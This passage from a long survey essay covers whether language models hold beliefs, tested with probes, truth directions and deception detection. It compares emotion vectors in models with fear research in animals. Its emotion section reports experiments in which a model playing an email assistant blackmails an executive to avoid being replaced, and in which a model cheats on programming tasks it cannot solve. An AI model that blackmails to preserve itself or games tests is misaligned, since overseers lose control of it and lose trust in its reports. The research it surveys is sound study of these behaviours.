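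Other critics deny that everyday psychology assumes anything about how the mind stores information. Bogdan (2015) describes it as a practice of gathering, using and sharing information about other people, with no commitment to a particular mental architecture. In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, Egan argues that networks might fail to vindicate everyday psychology without showing it to be false. Similarly, tables exist even though quantum physics does not vindicate our ordinary idea of them.

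Bogdan's reply does not fully answer the Clouseau example. People do ask which of several reasons influenced someone, and they expect an answer. But answering may require less than Ramsey and colleagues supposed. To find out whether the hotel mattered, we could ask whether Clouseau would still have suspected the butler if he had thought the hotel was open, and then ask the same about the train. The answers depend on what would happen if one belief changed, and the beliefs need not be stored in separate places. We also ordinarily credit people with beliefs they have surely never stored. Most adults believe that 4,017 is greater than 12, though few have ever considered it.

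Two pieces of information can also be separable when they share the same units, as the sum and the difference were in the imaginary car. Network A was too small to keep everything it had learned separate in this way, because its four hidden units allow only four independent directions. A layer of a language model has thousands of units, so a piece of information can have its own effects even when it is spread across all of them.

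*Industrial grade realism about beliefs* (2019), by Eric Schwitzgebel, describes two options for philosophers who hold that beliefs are discrete inner representations. They can insist that the mind contains structures much like sentences, which Schwitzgebel calls a risky bet against recent trends such as deep learning. They can instead allow that the structures underlying a belief differ greatly from the sentence we use to report it, which is safer but gives them less to look for.

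Language models also weaken an old complaint about networks. Critics told Ramsey and colleagues that a person can learn where the keys are from one remark, whereas a network would need massive retraining. A user can now tell a language model where the keys are, and it can use the information at once because the information is in its activations and its weights don't have to change. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes dispositional beliefs, which a network would store in its weights, from occurrent beliefs, which are active at the moment. Ramsey and colleagues' 1990 argument was about stored beliefs, but most later research has looked for occurrent ones, by checking whether activations show that a network is treating a statement as true.

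### Four criteria for a belief

Economists can measure how strongly a person believes something by paying her for forecasts. Under one scheme, she announces a probability x and gets 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − x² dollars if it does not. If she thinks the chance is 0.7, she can expect 79 cents for announcing 0.7, 75 cents for announcing 0.5 and 70 cents for announcing 1, so she expects to earn the most by reporting what she believes. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that nobody can pay a language model, and that it might not care about money. They propose looking inside the model, where researchers can read and change every number, and they give four criteria for calling an internal state belief-like.

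| Criterion | What it requires | A test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state usually marks true statements as true, on topics where the model should know the answer | Compare a probe's verdicts with settled facts |
| Coherence | The verdicts roughly obey logic and probability, and survive rewording | Check that "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" get opposite verdicts |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading the state works across subjects | Train a probe on statements about cities and test it on plants |
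| Use | The model relies on the state to produce its output | Change the state and see whether the answers get worse |

A state can meet each criterion more or less fully, and the more fully it meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief. Accuracy is one of the criteria because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model succeeds. A model can still have false beliefs, but researchers should start with easy cases, just as someone learning an unknown language from its speakers starts with remarks about the weather.

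Neither accuracy nor coherence alone is enough to show that a probe detects a network's beliefs. Researchers can test accuracy only on settled questions, where truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe. Coherence is easier to test because researchers don't need to know the answers. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a probe that gives "even" a probability of 0.8 should give "odd" 0.2. But what is true in a particular novel is also roughly coherent, as is much of what most Westerners believe, so a coherent probe may be tracking one of these instead of truth.

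A researcher could try to test whether a probe tracks truth or popular opinion by using common misconceptions, such as the claim that bats are blind. If the probe marks this claim as true, it may be tracking popular opinion. But the model might also share the misconception, and then the probe is detecting the model's belief correctly. The probe's accuracy can't distinguish these possibilities, so the researcher also has to examine how the model uses the information.

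### Looking for truth in the activations

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes to classify statements as true or false from a language model's activations, with high accuracy. The statements included "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", but none contained a negation. In *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", and accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about the same as guessing. Training the probes on some other negated sentences did not solve the problem. A probe for what the model believes should also work on negated statements.

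Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used cleaner sets of simple statements. Their probes use the difference between the average activations for true and false statements as a direction. According to Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Marks and Tegmark argued that large enough models separate true from false statements along a line, in a way that carries over between datasets. But the direction seemed to differ between positive and negative statements about cities, and one explanation that Marks and Tegmark considered was that models have several truth directions rather than a single unified one.

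Bürger and colleagues found a pattern that could explain these results. As Friedman and Duede describe it, models have one general truth direction and another that depends on whether the statement is affirmative or negative. The table uses made-up values to show how this could work.

| Statement | General direction | Direction that depends on negation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
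| Paris is in Japan (false) | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The directions agree in the first two rows, so training a probe only on affirmative statements can't separate the two, and the probe may learn their sum. That sum is 0 for both negative statements, so the probe does no better than chance on them. A probe trained on all four rows can learn the general direction instead. The early probes may therefore have failed because of their training data rather than because the models had no state that tracked truth.

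Friedman and Duede object that a mind like ours would be unlikely to have a truth direction that it used only in special cases. But nobody knows how human brains encode the truth of a negative sentence, so this difference between models and people is speculative. If a model's answers depended only on the general direction, the special-case direction could reflect how the model processes "not".

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four criteria together. They trained linear probes on the residual stream (the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to) and on single attention heads (the components that move information from earlier words to later ones). In large models, the probes were strongly sensitive to truth, which supports accuracy. The models' behavior changed reliably when they were steered along the probes' directions, which supports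 use. Probes trained on varied data found directions that were consistent across subjects, as uniformity requires. Coherence was the weakest result, only moderate across models. The researchers measured it with calibrated probes, whose output probabilities match how often the statements are true, and by testing probes on datasets they had not been trained on. The results were most encouraging in single heads.

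Their success with uniformity fits the explanation from Bürger and colleagues, because varied training data would help a probe ignore directions that work for only some kinds of statement. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have propositional attitudes on some standard accounts of belief, such as minimal functionalism. This conclusion depends on those accounts, so a philosopher who requires more of a belief can accept their measurements but reject the conclusion.

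Imperfect coherence may not matter much, since people's beliefs are not perfectly coherent either. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how far a set of probe probabilities is from the nearest coherent set. For example, if a probe gives a statement 0.7 and its negation 0.4, the probabilities add up to 1.1, and the nearest coherent pair is 0.65 and 0.35. The adjustments needed were generally modest, but the statements came from controlled factual subjects. The paper also treats the probabilities as estimates of how strongly the model's representations support a statement, not as direct observations of the model's degree of belief.

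Size alone does not seem to make models more consistent. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (2026) tested this with multiple-choice questions in which every option was correct, so a model could show a consistent view without having to find a right answer. Further training on code and mathematics improved consistency, but the models with this training made more logical errors.

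### Whether the network uses what the probe reads

To test whether a model used the activations that seemed to encode truth, Marks and Tegmark asked it whether statements such as "Paris is in France" were true or false. They then altered those activations and measured how the probabilities of the words "True" and "False" changed. If the model's answers reliably get worse, this is evidence that it was using the activations. But altering activations that only made the word "True" more likely could have the same effect, so the test is more convincing when the behaviour it measures does not involve those words.

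*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) provides such a test by studying retraction, in which a model gives an answer and then says it was wrong. Models tended to retract answers that a probe classified as believed incorrect and to stand by those it classified as believed correct, even when the classification did not match the facts. Steering the model towards "incorrect" strongly promoted retraction, and steering it towards "correct" suppressed it.

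The change happened in two steps. First, the steered model was more likely to continue after its answer, for example by giving the birthplace of the person it had just named, which could help it check the answer. Then it paid more attention to its answer. This is much closer to what a belief does than a change in the probability of one word would be. Someone who doubts her answer looks for more information before she takes it back, whether or not the doubt is justified.

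The effects a belief should have are harder to specify in general. Steering a network from singular to plural should change "is" to "are", but Herrmann and Levinstein note that a belief has no such simple effect, because what it does depends on what else is going on. An honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with true beliefs, but the deceptive one would hide them rather than report them. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore do not think anyone has a comprehensive test for use yet.

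In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that language models have inner representations, but they leave open whether the models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They consider several philosophical theories of representation, on which an inner state represents something because it carries information about it, is caused by it, shares its structure, or has acquired the function of indicating it. They argue that language models satisfy key conditions of each theory. The case for inner representations is fairly robust because it does not depend on which theory is right. But having beliefs, desires and intentions also requires stable dispositions to act. Goldstein and Levinstein found some evidence for such dispositions, particularly in games, but judged the data inconclusive.

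### From a concept to an attitude

Chalmers calls the project of explaining an AI system by its attitudes to propositions "propositional interpretability". His long-term goal is a "thought log", a running record of the most relevant things that a system believes, wants or supposes. Most feature labels identify only concepts, which do not determine a proposition. If features for "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system may be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even a label that identified a proposition would leave out the system's attitude to it. A system that represents a war breaking out may believe that it has happened, have it as a goal, or be supposing it for the sake of argument.

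The first gap is illustrated by a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and to descriptions of it in many languages. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) report in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that when researchers fixed this feature at ten times its maximum normal activity, the model claimed to be the bridge, though it had previously said that it had no physical form. The feature clearly affects what the model says, but we can't infer from its normal activity that the model believes anything in particular about the bridge, because the feature would presumably be active for both "The bridge is in Ohio" and "The bridge is in California".

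Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, found something like the second gap inside language models. They told models that Anna believes a cup is blue when it is red. Capable models answer "blue" when asked what Anna thinks and "red" when asked about the cup. The researchers traced this to two separable mechanisms, one that holds a value, here the colour, and another that selects which value the question calls for. Their project web page reports that when they transferred the value from one kind of question to the other, the answer moved 95% of the way towards the transferred value in Qwen2.5-14B, 89% in Mistral-7B and 87% in OLMo-2-7B, compared with a baseline of about 3%.

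The value "blue" therefore seems to carry no tag marking it as Anna's belief or as a fact. Someone who decoded "the cup is blue" from that part of the network would have found the content but not the attitude, which depends on how other parts of the network use that content. Even the content may be fragile, since Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) found in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* that models' representations of other people's beliefs were structured but easily disrupted by changes to the prompt.

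Chalmers accepts that the everyday terms "belief" and "desire" may be crude, as the Churchlands have long argued, and expects researchers to refine them. He also proposes a broader category, generalised propositional attitudes, which would include a thermostat's representation of the current temperature and its goal of reaching a different one. This avoids the question of whether a system needs a mind to believe something. But it also makes the claim that a network has such attitudes much less surprising, and a critic of mental words could accept that claim with little change to their position.

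Beckmann and Queloz also prefer a graded description, and distinguish three kinds of understanding. A network has conceptual understanding when a feature connects different descriptions of one thing, as the bridge feature does. It has state-of-the-world understanding when it connects features into facts, such as the fact that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and tracks changes. It has principled understanding when it replaces many memorised facts with a compact procedure that produces them all.

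The best evidence for principled understanding is "grokking", in which a network seems only to memorise its examples for a long time, then abruptly begins to solve new ones. Its internal complexity usually falls at the same time. A network that has learned addition this way has no separate state for 17 + 5 = 22, and presumably neither do most adults who believe it. This is another reason to doubt that common sense requires a separate stored state for every belief.

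Beckmann and Queloz add that sophisticated mechanisms coexist with crude ones in the same model. The model may answer one question from a general rule and a similar one from a superficial association between words. The uniformity criterion could therefore hold for only some of a model's knowledge, so "Does the model have beliefs?" may be too broad a question.

### Believing something or only accepting it

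Friedman and Duede argue that a state could meet all four criteria and still not be a belief, because the model might only accept the statement for the purpose at hand. Better probes of the same kind would not solve this problem. They take the distinction between belief and acceptance from the philosopher Michael Bratman. A climber might believe that her old rope is sound but, above a long drop, act on the assumption that it is unsafe. She accepts that the rope is unsafe without believing it. Above a soft landing she would trust the rope, with no new evidence about it.

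What a person accepts guides her actions and has to fit reasonably well with the rest of her plan. People also accept things in every area of life, and on undisputed facts they usually accept what is true. Acceptance can therefore pass tests of use, coherence, uniformity and accuracy. Friedman and Duede say that philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance in another way, on the grounds that beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, whereas what people accept varies with what is at stake. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science also reports that most accounts take beliefs to be more or less responsive to evidence.

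This objection succeeds against the criteria as Herrmann and Levinstein state them. Their uniformity criterion comes closest to answering it, but it covers changes of subject, such as from cities to plants, not changes in the stakes. They considered requiring that beliefs also stay stable over time, but left this for later work.

Friedman and Duede also think that current probes are too coarse to tell belief from acceptance, which is less convincing. A researcher could describe a mushroom to a model and read the truth direction for "This mushroom is edible", then add to the same description that a child is about to eat it. If the model became more cautious but the reading did not change, the reading would behave like a belief. If the reading dropped, it would behave more like acceptance. She could then keep the stakes the same and change the description, for instance by giving the mushroom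 white gills, which should change a belief. It is difficult to write prompts in which the stakes are not also evidence, since a story about a child and a mushroom may suggest that the mushroom is poisonous.

This experiment uses the same probe as before but systematically changes the context. Friedman and Duede themselves want to combine tools for examining a model's internals with tests of its behaviour in many settings, so their objection counts more against inferring a belief from a single kind of prompt than against examining internals. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) uses only a model's outputs to test whether one number for its supposed belief can predict its answers to many different questions.

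The test also assumes that beliefs stay the same across contexts. Some philosophers think people's beliefs are fragmented, so a person may have one belief available at work and a conflicting one at home. If they are right, a reading that changed with the context could still reflect a belief, and changing the evidence would be more informative than changing the context.

Anthropic researchers compared two ways of giving models false facts, although the comparison was not designed to test for acceptance. They either stated the facts in the prompt or trained the models on many synthetic documents that took them for granted. Prompted models abandoned the false facts under pressure. A trained Qwen model still maintained that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F, even after reasoning for nearly 1,000 tokens. The prompted models behaved rather like someone who accepts a claim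 for the length of a conversation. The trained model behaved more like a believer, which is unsurprising, since almost all its recent training text about cakes supported the claim. Trained-in facts were more brittle when they contradicted basic knowledge of the world.

### Role-play and context

Prompts may change a model's beliefs as well as what it accepts, so its beliefs may not be whatever stays constant across prompts. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) give reasons to suspect this in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They wanted clear examples of deceptive and honest answers to test methods of detecting deception, but often couldn't tell which was which.

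Suppose a model lists three faults in a kettle. In another conversation, its instructions say that it works for the manufacturer and that the kettle has no known faults, and the model tells a customer that there are none. The model may be lying, or it may be playing a salesperson, as it would in a scene from a play. It may also have believed the instructions and changed its view, in which case its answer is honest. Smith and colleagues found prompts that appeared to change a model's beliefs in this way. Many of the available examples of deception are ambiguous because researchers often use fictional scenarios to produce them, since models readily play deceptive characters but are otherwise reluctant to deceive.

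One proposed solution is to ignore the model's intentions and look only for lies, meaning statements the model believes to be false. But this still requires knowing what the model believes in that context, and it leaves open whether the network or the character holds the belief.

Even the wording of a user's remark can influence a model's answer. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) paired facts with different ways a user might express a belief, and tested 16 models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. Some expressions persuaded models more consistently than others. Larger models, and those trained to follow instructions, tended to go along with the user less. Responding to wording can be rational, since a confident speaker is sometimes better informed. But an answer that depends on the user's phrasing is weak evidence that the model has a stable belief.

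Probes may not resolve these cases either. In ordinary factual text, what is true in the world and what is true according to the text are nearly always the same, so a probe trained on such text could learn to detect either. Suppose the probe classifies "Bad air causes cholera" as true while a model is playing a physician in 1840. The model's belief may have changed, or the probe may have been tracking what is true according to the text all along.

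To find out, a researcher could interrupt the role-play by writing, as a user outside the story, that her son has just caught cholera and asking what she should do. If the model's answer is to give him clean water and rehydration salts and get him to a hospital, it was still relying on the modern account of the disease. If the answer is to open a window, the role has changed the account the model relies on as well as the words it produces in character.

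## Fear in the amygdala and emotion features in language models

A researcher can say that a network believes something without suggesting that it feels anything. This is harder with "fear", because most people take the word to mean a feeling. In 1948 the psychologists Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl used "surplus meaning" for whatever a theoretical term implies beyond the observations that support it. Neuroscientists who study the amygdala, a small structure deep in each temporal lobe, have long argued about the surplus meaning of "fear". Researchers who find emotion features in language models now face much the same argument.

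### How a rat learns that a tone means danger

In threat conditioning, a rat hears a tone and then gets a brief shock to its feet. After a few pairings, the tone alone makes the rat freeze and raises its blood pressure. Signals about the tone and the shock meet in the lateral part of the amygdala, where the pairing strengthens the connections that carry the tone signal. The tone can then activate the central part of the amygdala, which sends signals to the periaqueductal grey, a midbrain region that produces freezing, and to the hypothalamus, which raises blood pressure. In 1988 Joseph LeDoux and colleagues damaged the periaqueductal grey and the hypothalamus separately. Damage to the periaqueductal grey stopped the freezing but not the rise in blood pressure, while damage to the hypothalamus stopped the rise in blood pressure but not the freezing.

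"Fear" is a convenient name for whatever comes between the tone and these responses. Suppose four kinds of threat each affect four responses. Connecting every threat directly to every response takes 16 links, but only eight are needed if every threat raises the same inner state and that state drives each response. This simpler account is also risky, because it implies that the responses rise and fall together whatever the threat. MacCorquodale and Meehl called a term that only summarises such relations an intervening variable, and contrasted it with a hypothetical construct, which refers to something unobserved and so has surplus meaning.

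LeDoux once used the term "fear system" for the amygdala's role in detecting and responding to danger. According to *Understanding Emotions*, he later called this a mistake, because people now use "fear" only for the conscious feeling. The rat experiments measured freezing and blood pressure, not what the rats felt. But someone who hears that scientists have found the fear circuit will naturally think they have found where the feeling comes from.

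LeDoux (2022), in *As soon as there was life, there was danger*, therefore writes of a defensive survival circuit, which detects threats and starts defensive behaviour and the bodily changes that support it. He suggests that the ability to detect and respond to danger may be older than nervous systems. A bacterium that swims away from a poison has this ability, but few people would call it afraid. LeDoux thinks cognitive circuits in the cortex produce fear itself. His objection to the word "fear" does not depend on that theory, because even if the amygdala did produce the feeling, the rat experiments would not have shown it.

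*Putting the "mental" back in "mental disorders"* describes how the two meanings of "fear" became mixed. Jaak Panksepp took the defensive behaviour of rats as evidence that inherited brain systems produce both the behaviour and the feeling, in rats and in people. Many scientists in a more behaviourist tradition used "fear" to mean a state of the amygdala, without implying any feeling. But when they discussed what their results meant for anxious patients, they often used the word in its everyday sense, the only one most of the public knew.

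### Fear as a function, and fear without a signature

Michael Fanselow keeps the word "fear" and defines it, in a passage quoted in *Tonic immobility and phenomenal consciousness in animals*, as "the activation of the defensive behavioral system", which gives rise to bodily, behavioural and subjective reactions to threat. Ralph Adolphs also defines fear by its function, as a state that links certain situations to a set of responses, and treats the feeling as a separate question. On either definition, a rat that freezes at the tone can be afraid regardless of what it feels.

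Lisa Feldman Barrett doubts that fear corresponds to a single kind of brain state. A frightened person may freeze, run, attack or lie awake worrying, and Barrett holds that the brain assembles each instance of fear from general-purpose processes to suit the situation. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) cites a meta-analysis that supports her view. In it, Lindquist and colleagues pooled hundreds of brain-imaging studies and found that separate emotions did not consistently or specifically activate distinct regions.

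That does not rule out a pattern spread over many regions, and *A distributed fMRI-based signature for the subjective experience of fear* describes one. Barrett could still deny that this is a signature in her sense, because a classifier can learn a pattern that occurs in no individual person. Suppose fear raised activity only in region A in half the participants and only in region B in the other half. A classifier that added A and B could detect fear in everyone, even though fear raised activity in different regions in the two groups.

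### Panic without an amygdala

Urbach–Wiethe disease, a rare genetic condition, can destroy the amygdala on both sides of the brain. *Subregional Shape Alterations in the Amygdala in Patients with Panic Disorder* cites studies of a patient with such damage who could not acquire conditioned responses to unpleasant stimuli or recognise fearful ones. People with this damage can still panic, which suggests that not all fear comes from the amygdala. In 2013 Justin Feinstein and colleagues asked three of them to inhale 35% carbon dioxide, and all three had panic attacks, compared with 3 of 12 people with intact brains. If a quarter of people panic at this dose, three unrelated people would all panic about 1.6% of the time. Two of the patients were identical twins, however, so the probability that all three would panic by chance is higher than that.

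The gas also causes something like panic in healthy people. Griez, Colasanti and colleagues (2007), in *Carbon Dioxide Inhalation Induces Dose-Dependent and Age-Related Negative Affectivity*, gave 64 healthy people mixtures with 0, 9, 17.5 and 35% carbon dioxide, without telling them which was which. Higher doses made them feel worse, and their descriptions matched the psychiatric definition of panic. Reactions vary, however. *Understanding rat emotional responses to CO2* cites a finding that fear and anxiety increased in only half of healthy participants who took two breaths at concentrations between 9 and 35%.

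The patients' panic shows that people can feel fear without an amygdala, but it less clearly favours LeDoux over Fanselow. The gas can cause strong bodily responses in these patients as well as strong reported feelings, so the damage did not separate the two. Fanselow could say that suffocation activates the defensive system by another route, perhaps through the hypothalamus and brainstem.

A result from people with intact brains is harder for Fanselow to explain. Under threat, people blink harder at a sudden noise, and the amygdala and nearby tissue seem to strengthen the blink. *Defensive eye-blink startle responses in a human experimental model of anxiety* reports evidence that carbon dioxide can cause anxious feelings and bodily arousal without the defensive behaviour that the amygdala coordinates. If one inner state drove all three responses, they should have increased together. Fanselow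 could divide fear into two states, one for suffocation and one for threats such as the tone. That would be reasonable, but each further division would save fewer links between threats and responses and make "fear" a less useful summary.

### One direction for each of 171 emotions

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) also defines emotion words by function. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write short stories in which characters experience one of 171 emotions, such as "happy", "afraid" or "brooding". They then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its activations. Hollowell's *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) describes the procedure in more detail. The 205,200 stories covered 100 topics, with 12 stories for each emotion on each topic. For each story, the researchers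 averaged the activations from the 50th token (a word or part of one) onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. They then averaged the results across all the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average for all 171 emotions.

Suppose a network had two units, with average activations of (0.8, 0.3) for stories about fear and (0.4, 0.5) for all the stories. The "afraid" vector would be the difference, (0.4, −0.2). Part of this difference could come from features of the text unrelated to emotion. The researchers therefore recorded activations on neutral dialogues, found the main directions in which these varied, and removed those directions from every emotion vector. If the neutral dialogues varied only in unit 2, this would leave (0.4, 0).

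The vectors were arranged rather like human ratings of emotions. The direction in which they varied most correlated with valence (how pleasant an emotion is) at 0.81, and the next correlated with arousal (how excited or calm it is) at 0.66. Each vector responded most strongly to passages clearly linked to its emotion.

In a better test, a user reported taking Tylenol and asked for advice, and only the stated dose varied. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the model's reply, and the "calm" vector became less active. This pattern would be expected from a detector of danger rather than a detector of frightened language. LeDoux's question about the rats therefore applies here too, because "threat" describes the result just as well as "afraid" does.

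### What steering changed

Anthropic's researchers then tested whether the vectors affected behaviour. They had the model choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, which ranged from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. The model tended to choose activities that activated vectors for pleasant emotions. When the researchers steered the model with one of these vectors as it read an option, it became more likely to choose that option.

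In another test, the model played Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learned from emails that another system was about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. An early, unreleased version of the model used blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. Goldenberg and Gross report that steering towards "desperate" and away from "calm" raised this to 72%, and steering the opposite way reduced it to 0%.

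Unpleasant emotions differed in their effects. Moderate steering towards "anger" increased blackmail, but strong steering led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Steering away from "nervous" also increased blackmail. These results fit the everyday meanings of the words, since nervous people hesitate and furious people can act against their own interests. They would be stronger evidence that the labels are accurate if someone had predicted them, because one can also imagine a nervous assistant resorting to blackmail and a relaxed one refraining.

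The researchers also gave the model programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. The "desperate" vector became more active after each failure and peaked when the model considered cheating. Steering towards "desperate" increased cheating, and steering towards "calm" reduced it. The vector came from stories about characters in many situations, yet it affected how the model wrote code. This effect is the best reason to think "desperate" describes something general and not just a style of writing.

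Steering the model away from "calm" made it cheat more, with outbursts in capital letters. Steering it towards "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but the reasoning sometimes seemed composed. The model can therefore act on an emotion without showing it, much as freezing and blood pressure could change separately in the rats.

Anthropic says that these findings do not show whether a language model feels anything. It uses "functional emotions" to mean patterns of expression and behaviour that are modelled on human emotions and driven by representations of emotion concepts. The vectors also represent the emotions of other characters, so activity in the "afraid" vector may not concern the assistant.

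### Repeating the study on other models

Hollowell regenerated the stories with Claude and used them to extract vectors from Gemma 2 27B, a Google model that was not trained as an assistant. The correlation with valence was 0.72. The correlation with arousal was 0.67, but Hollowell does not count this as a replication because it depended on using all 171 emotions; the median correlation for random sets of 27 was 0.43. The correlation with valence was already 0.48 in the model's initial word vectors, so some of the arrangement comes from vocabulary rather than from anything the model computes about a situation.

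van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, found correlations with valence of up to 0.76 and 0.83 in two smaller models. Arousal depended on which model had written the stories, with correlations of at most 0.21 for one set and up to 0.45 for the other. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) compared five small-model architectures and found that they arranged 21 emotions similarly, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.92. Two of the models had opposite tendencies on a measure of compliance but still had a correlation of 0.81, so a shared arrangement of emotions does not determine how a model behaves.

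Hollowell also examined which tokens activated the vectors most in ordinary documents. For about half the vectors, the strongest response was to a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a word such as "the". The same was true of 66% of random directions, and the passages around these peaks in the emotion vectors usually fit the emotion. The strongest responses distinguished the emotions less finely than the labels do. At this extreme, the fear vectors behaved, in Hollowell's phrase, as "a single racing-heart detector". The 20 top passages for each of 16 fear words contained only 72 different peaks among the 320, and "frightened" and "scared" shared 19 of their 20 passages.

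Neither Hollowell nor van der Ben and colleagues tested steering. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering worked as expected in all nine models it tested, but its main results are increases in the target emotion's activation, which are weak evidence of whether a model would cheat or blackmail. *Under Pressure* (2026) comes closer to Anthropic's test because it measured how likely two models were to choose a shortcut when researchers added a "pressure" or a "calm" vector.

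| Model size | No steering | Pressure added | Calm added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 51.8% | 58.7% | 44.8% |
| 0.8 billion parameters | 15.8% | 11.8% | 27.2% |

The larger model behaved as the labels suggest, but the smaller one did the reverse. The test used only four prompts, so it is not strong evidence either way. If the reversal is real, a vector extracted in the standard way can have a label that wrongly predicts its effects.

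### Does the model have functional emotions?

Goldenberg and Gross allow that a machine could have emotions without a body or conscious feeling. They think emotions have two functions, to interpret a situation in context and to reorganise how a system processes what comes next. They see partial evidence of the first function in Claude, but say that a consistent "fear vector" looks more like a learned concept than an emotion, because human brains show varied patterns for the same emotion.

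Goldenberg and Gross are right to be suspicious of the consistency. Each vector is an average over 1,200 stories, so the method would produce a single vector for fear even if the model represented a fear of heights and a fear of disgrace quite differently. The vector's response to new passages and to the Tylenol dose is better evidence that different cases of fear have something in common. But they also say that an emotion need not take any particular physical form, and they accept that a crowd can be afraid. It is hard to see why having the same pattern each time should disqualify a state that functioned as fear.

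Their second objection is that the vectors change what the model produces without narrowing its attention, speeding its decisions or lastingly changing how it weighs new information. Each pass through the network follows the same fixed steps, but what the model attends to within those steps depends on its activations. In the experiments on retraction, steering a model towards "incorrect" made it pay more attention to its own answer. Researchers could test whether steering towards "afraid" draws a model's attention to signs of danger. Until they do, the evidence doesn't rule out that the vectors narrow attention.

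Goldenberg and Gross have a better case about duration. Anthropic describes the vectors as mostly local, meaning that they encode the emotion relevant to the current or next words and do not track Claude's emotional state over time. The rise of the "desperate" vector over a series of failed tests looks like an episode of emotion, but the model may be recomputing it each time from the failures recorded in its text.

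### What each choice of word costs

A neuroscientist who keeps "fear" and defines it by function can use one word for rats and people and study which responses go together, but readers will take the word in its everyday sense. If a drug stops rats from freezing, saying that it "reduces fear" suggests it will help patients who feel afraid, which nobody tested. *The ecology of human fear* notes that clinical researchers separate subjective apprehension, bodily arousal and avoidance, so the neuroscientist could at least state which of these she measured. An AI researcher who defines emotions by function must also say which functions count. A "desperate" feature counts as an emotion if it is enough to respond to certain situations and change behaviour in suitable ways, but not yet if an emotion must also reorganise attention for a while.

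Replacing the word avoids most of this. LeDoux's terms describe the conditioning experiments more accurately than "fear" does and predict freezing just as well. They make the results harder to connect with older papers and with patients' complaints, and they still don't describe only firing rates, since "threat" and "defensive" refer to what the activity is about and what it is for. In a language model, a neutral name such as "direction 112" would be a worse replacement, because it would hide where the vector came from and give no reason to try "calm" as a remedy for cheating. "The direction from stories about desperation" preserves both the origin and the reason without implying that the model is desperate, but few people would keep writing it out, and shorter descriptions soon acquire surplus meaning. For example, the Luo Lab, a neuroscience laboratory at Stanford, writes in a commentary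 that the experiments suggest a kind of "psychiatric monitoring and intervention" for language models, which implies that the model is a patient.

The remaining option is to reserve emotion words for felt states, as LeDoux does with "fear". He would not use the word for the defensive behaviour of animals that cannot say whether they feel it. This makes it harder to discuss some practical questions, such as what rats go through when laboratories kill them with carbon dioxide. *Understanding rat emotional responses to CO2* points out that people who inhale similar concentrations report feeling paralysed or wanting to flee, and that rats behave in ways that seem consistent with this. It takes the similarity as some reason to think that rats may feel something like anxiety, fear or panic. A scientist who followed LeDoux could still investigate this, but she would have to argue for the feeling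 separately instead of assuming it when she described the behaviour.

With a language model, verbal reports of fear are too easy to get. A model trained on human writing can produce fluent sentences about being afraid whether or not it feels anything, and its developers can train it to produce them more or less often. A researcher who reserves "fear" for felt states would therefore need another test before applying the word to a model, and the steering experiments do not provide one.

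## Goals and plans in animals and in artificial networks

In the early 1980s, the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed outcome devaluation, a test of whether a rat presses a lever in order to get food. The test gives the word "goal" an experimental meaning that doesn't depend on verbal reports or feelings.

### Pressing a lever for food that has lost its value

A rat that has learned to press a lever for food pellets may press because it wants the food and expects pressing to bring it. Or the sight of the lever may trigger a press because food has often followed pressing. Psychologists call the first kind of action goal-directed and the second a habit. The two can look identical, even in the number of presses per minute.

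*Investigating habits* describes how Adams separated them. After the training, he paired the food with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, so the rats developed an aversion to the food. Once they had tried it again and found it unpleasant, he returned them to the lever but gave them no food when they pressed. A rat that presses to get the food should press less, while a rat that presses from habit should press as much as before. Adams had to withhold the food because, if pressing still produced pellets, the rat could learn during the test that pressing now leads to something unpleasant, and even a habit would weaken.

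An animal might also press less just because it is full or unwell. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* avoids this problem by giving mice a nutritional drink for 45 minutes before the test. On one day the drink had the flavour they had earned by pressing, and on another it had a different one. The mice drank about the same amount on both days, but those with limited training pressed less after drinking the flavour they had earned.

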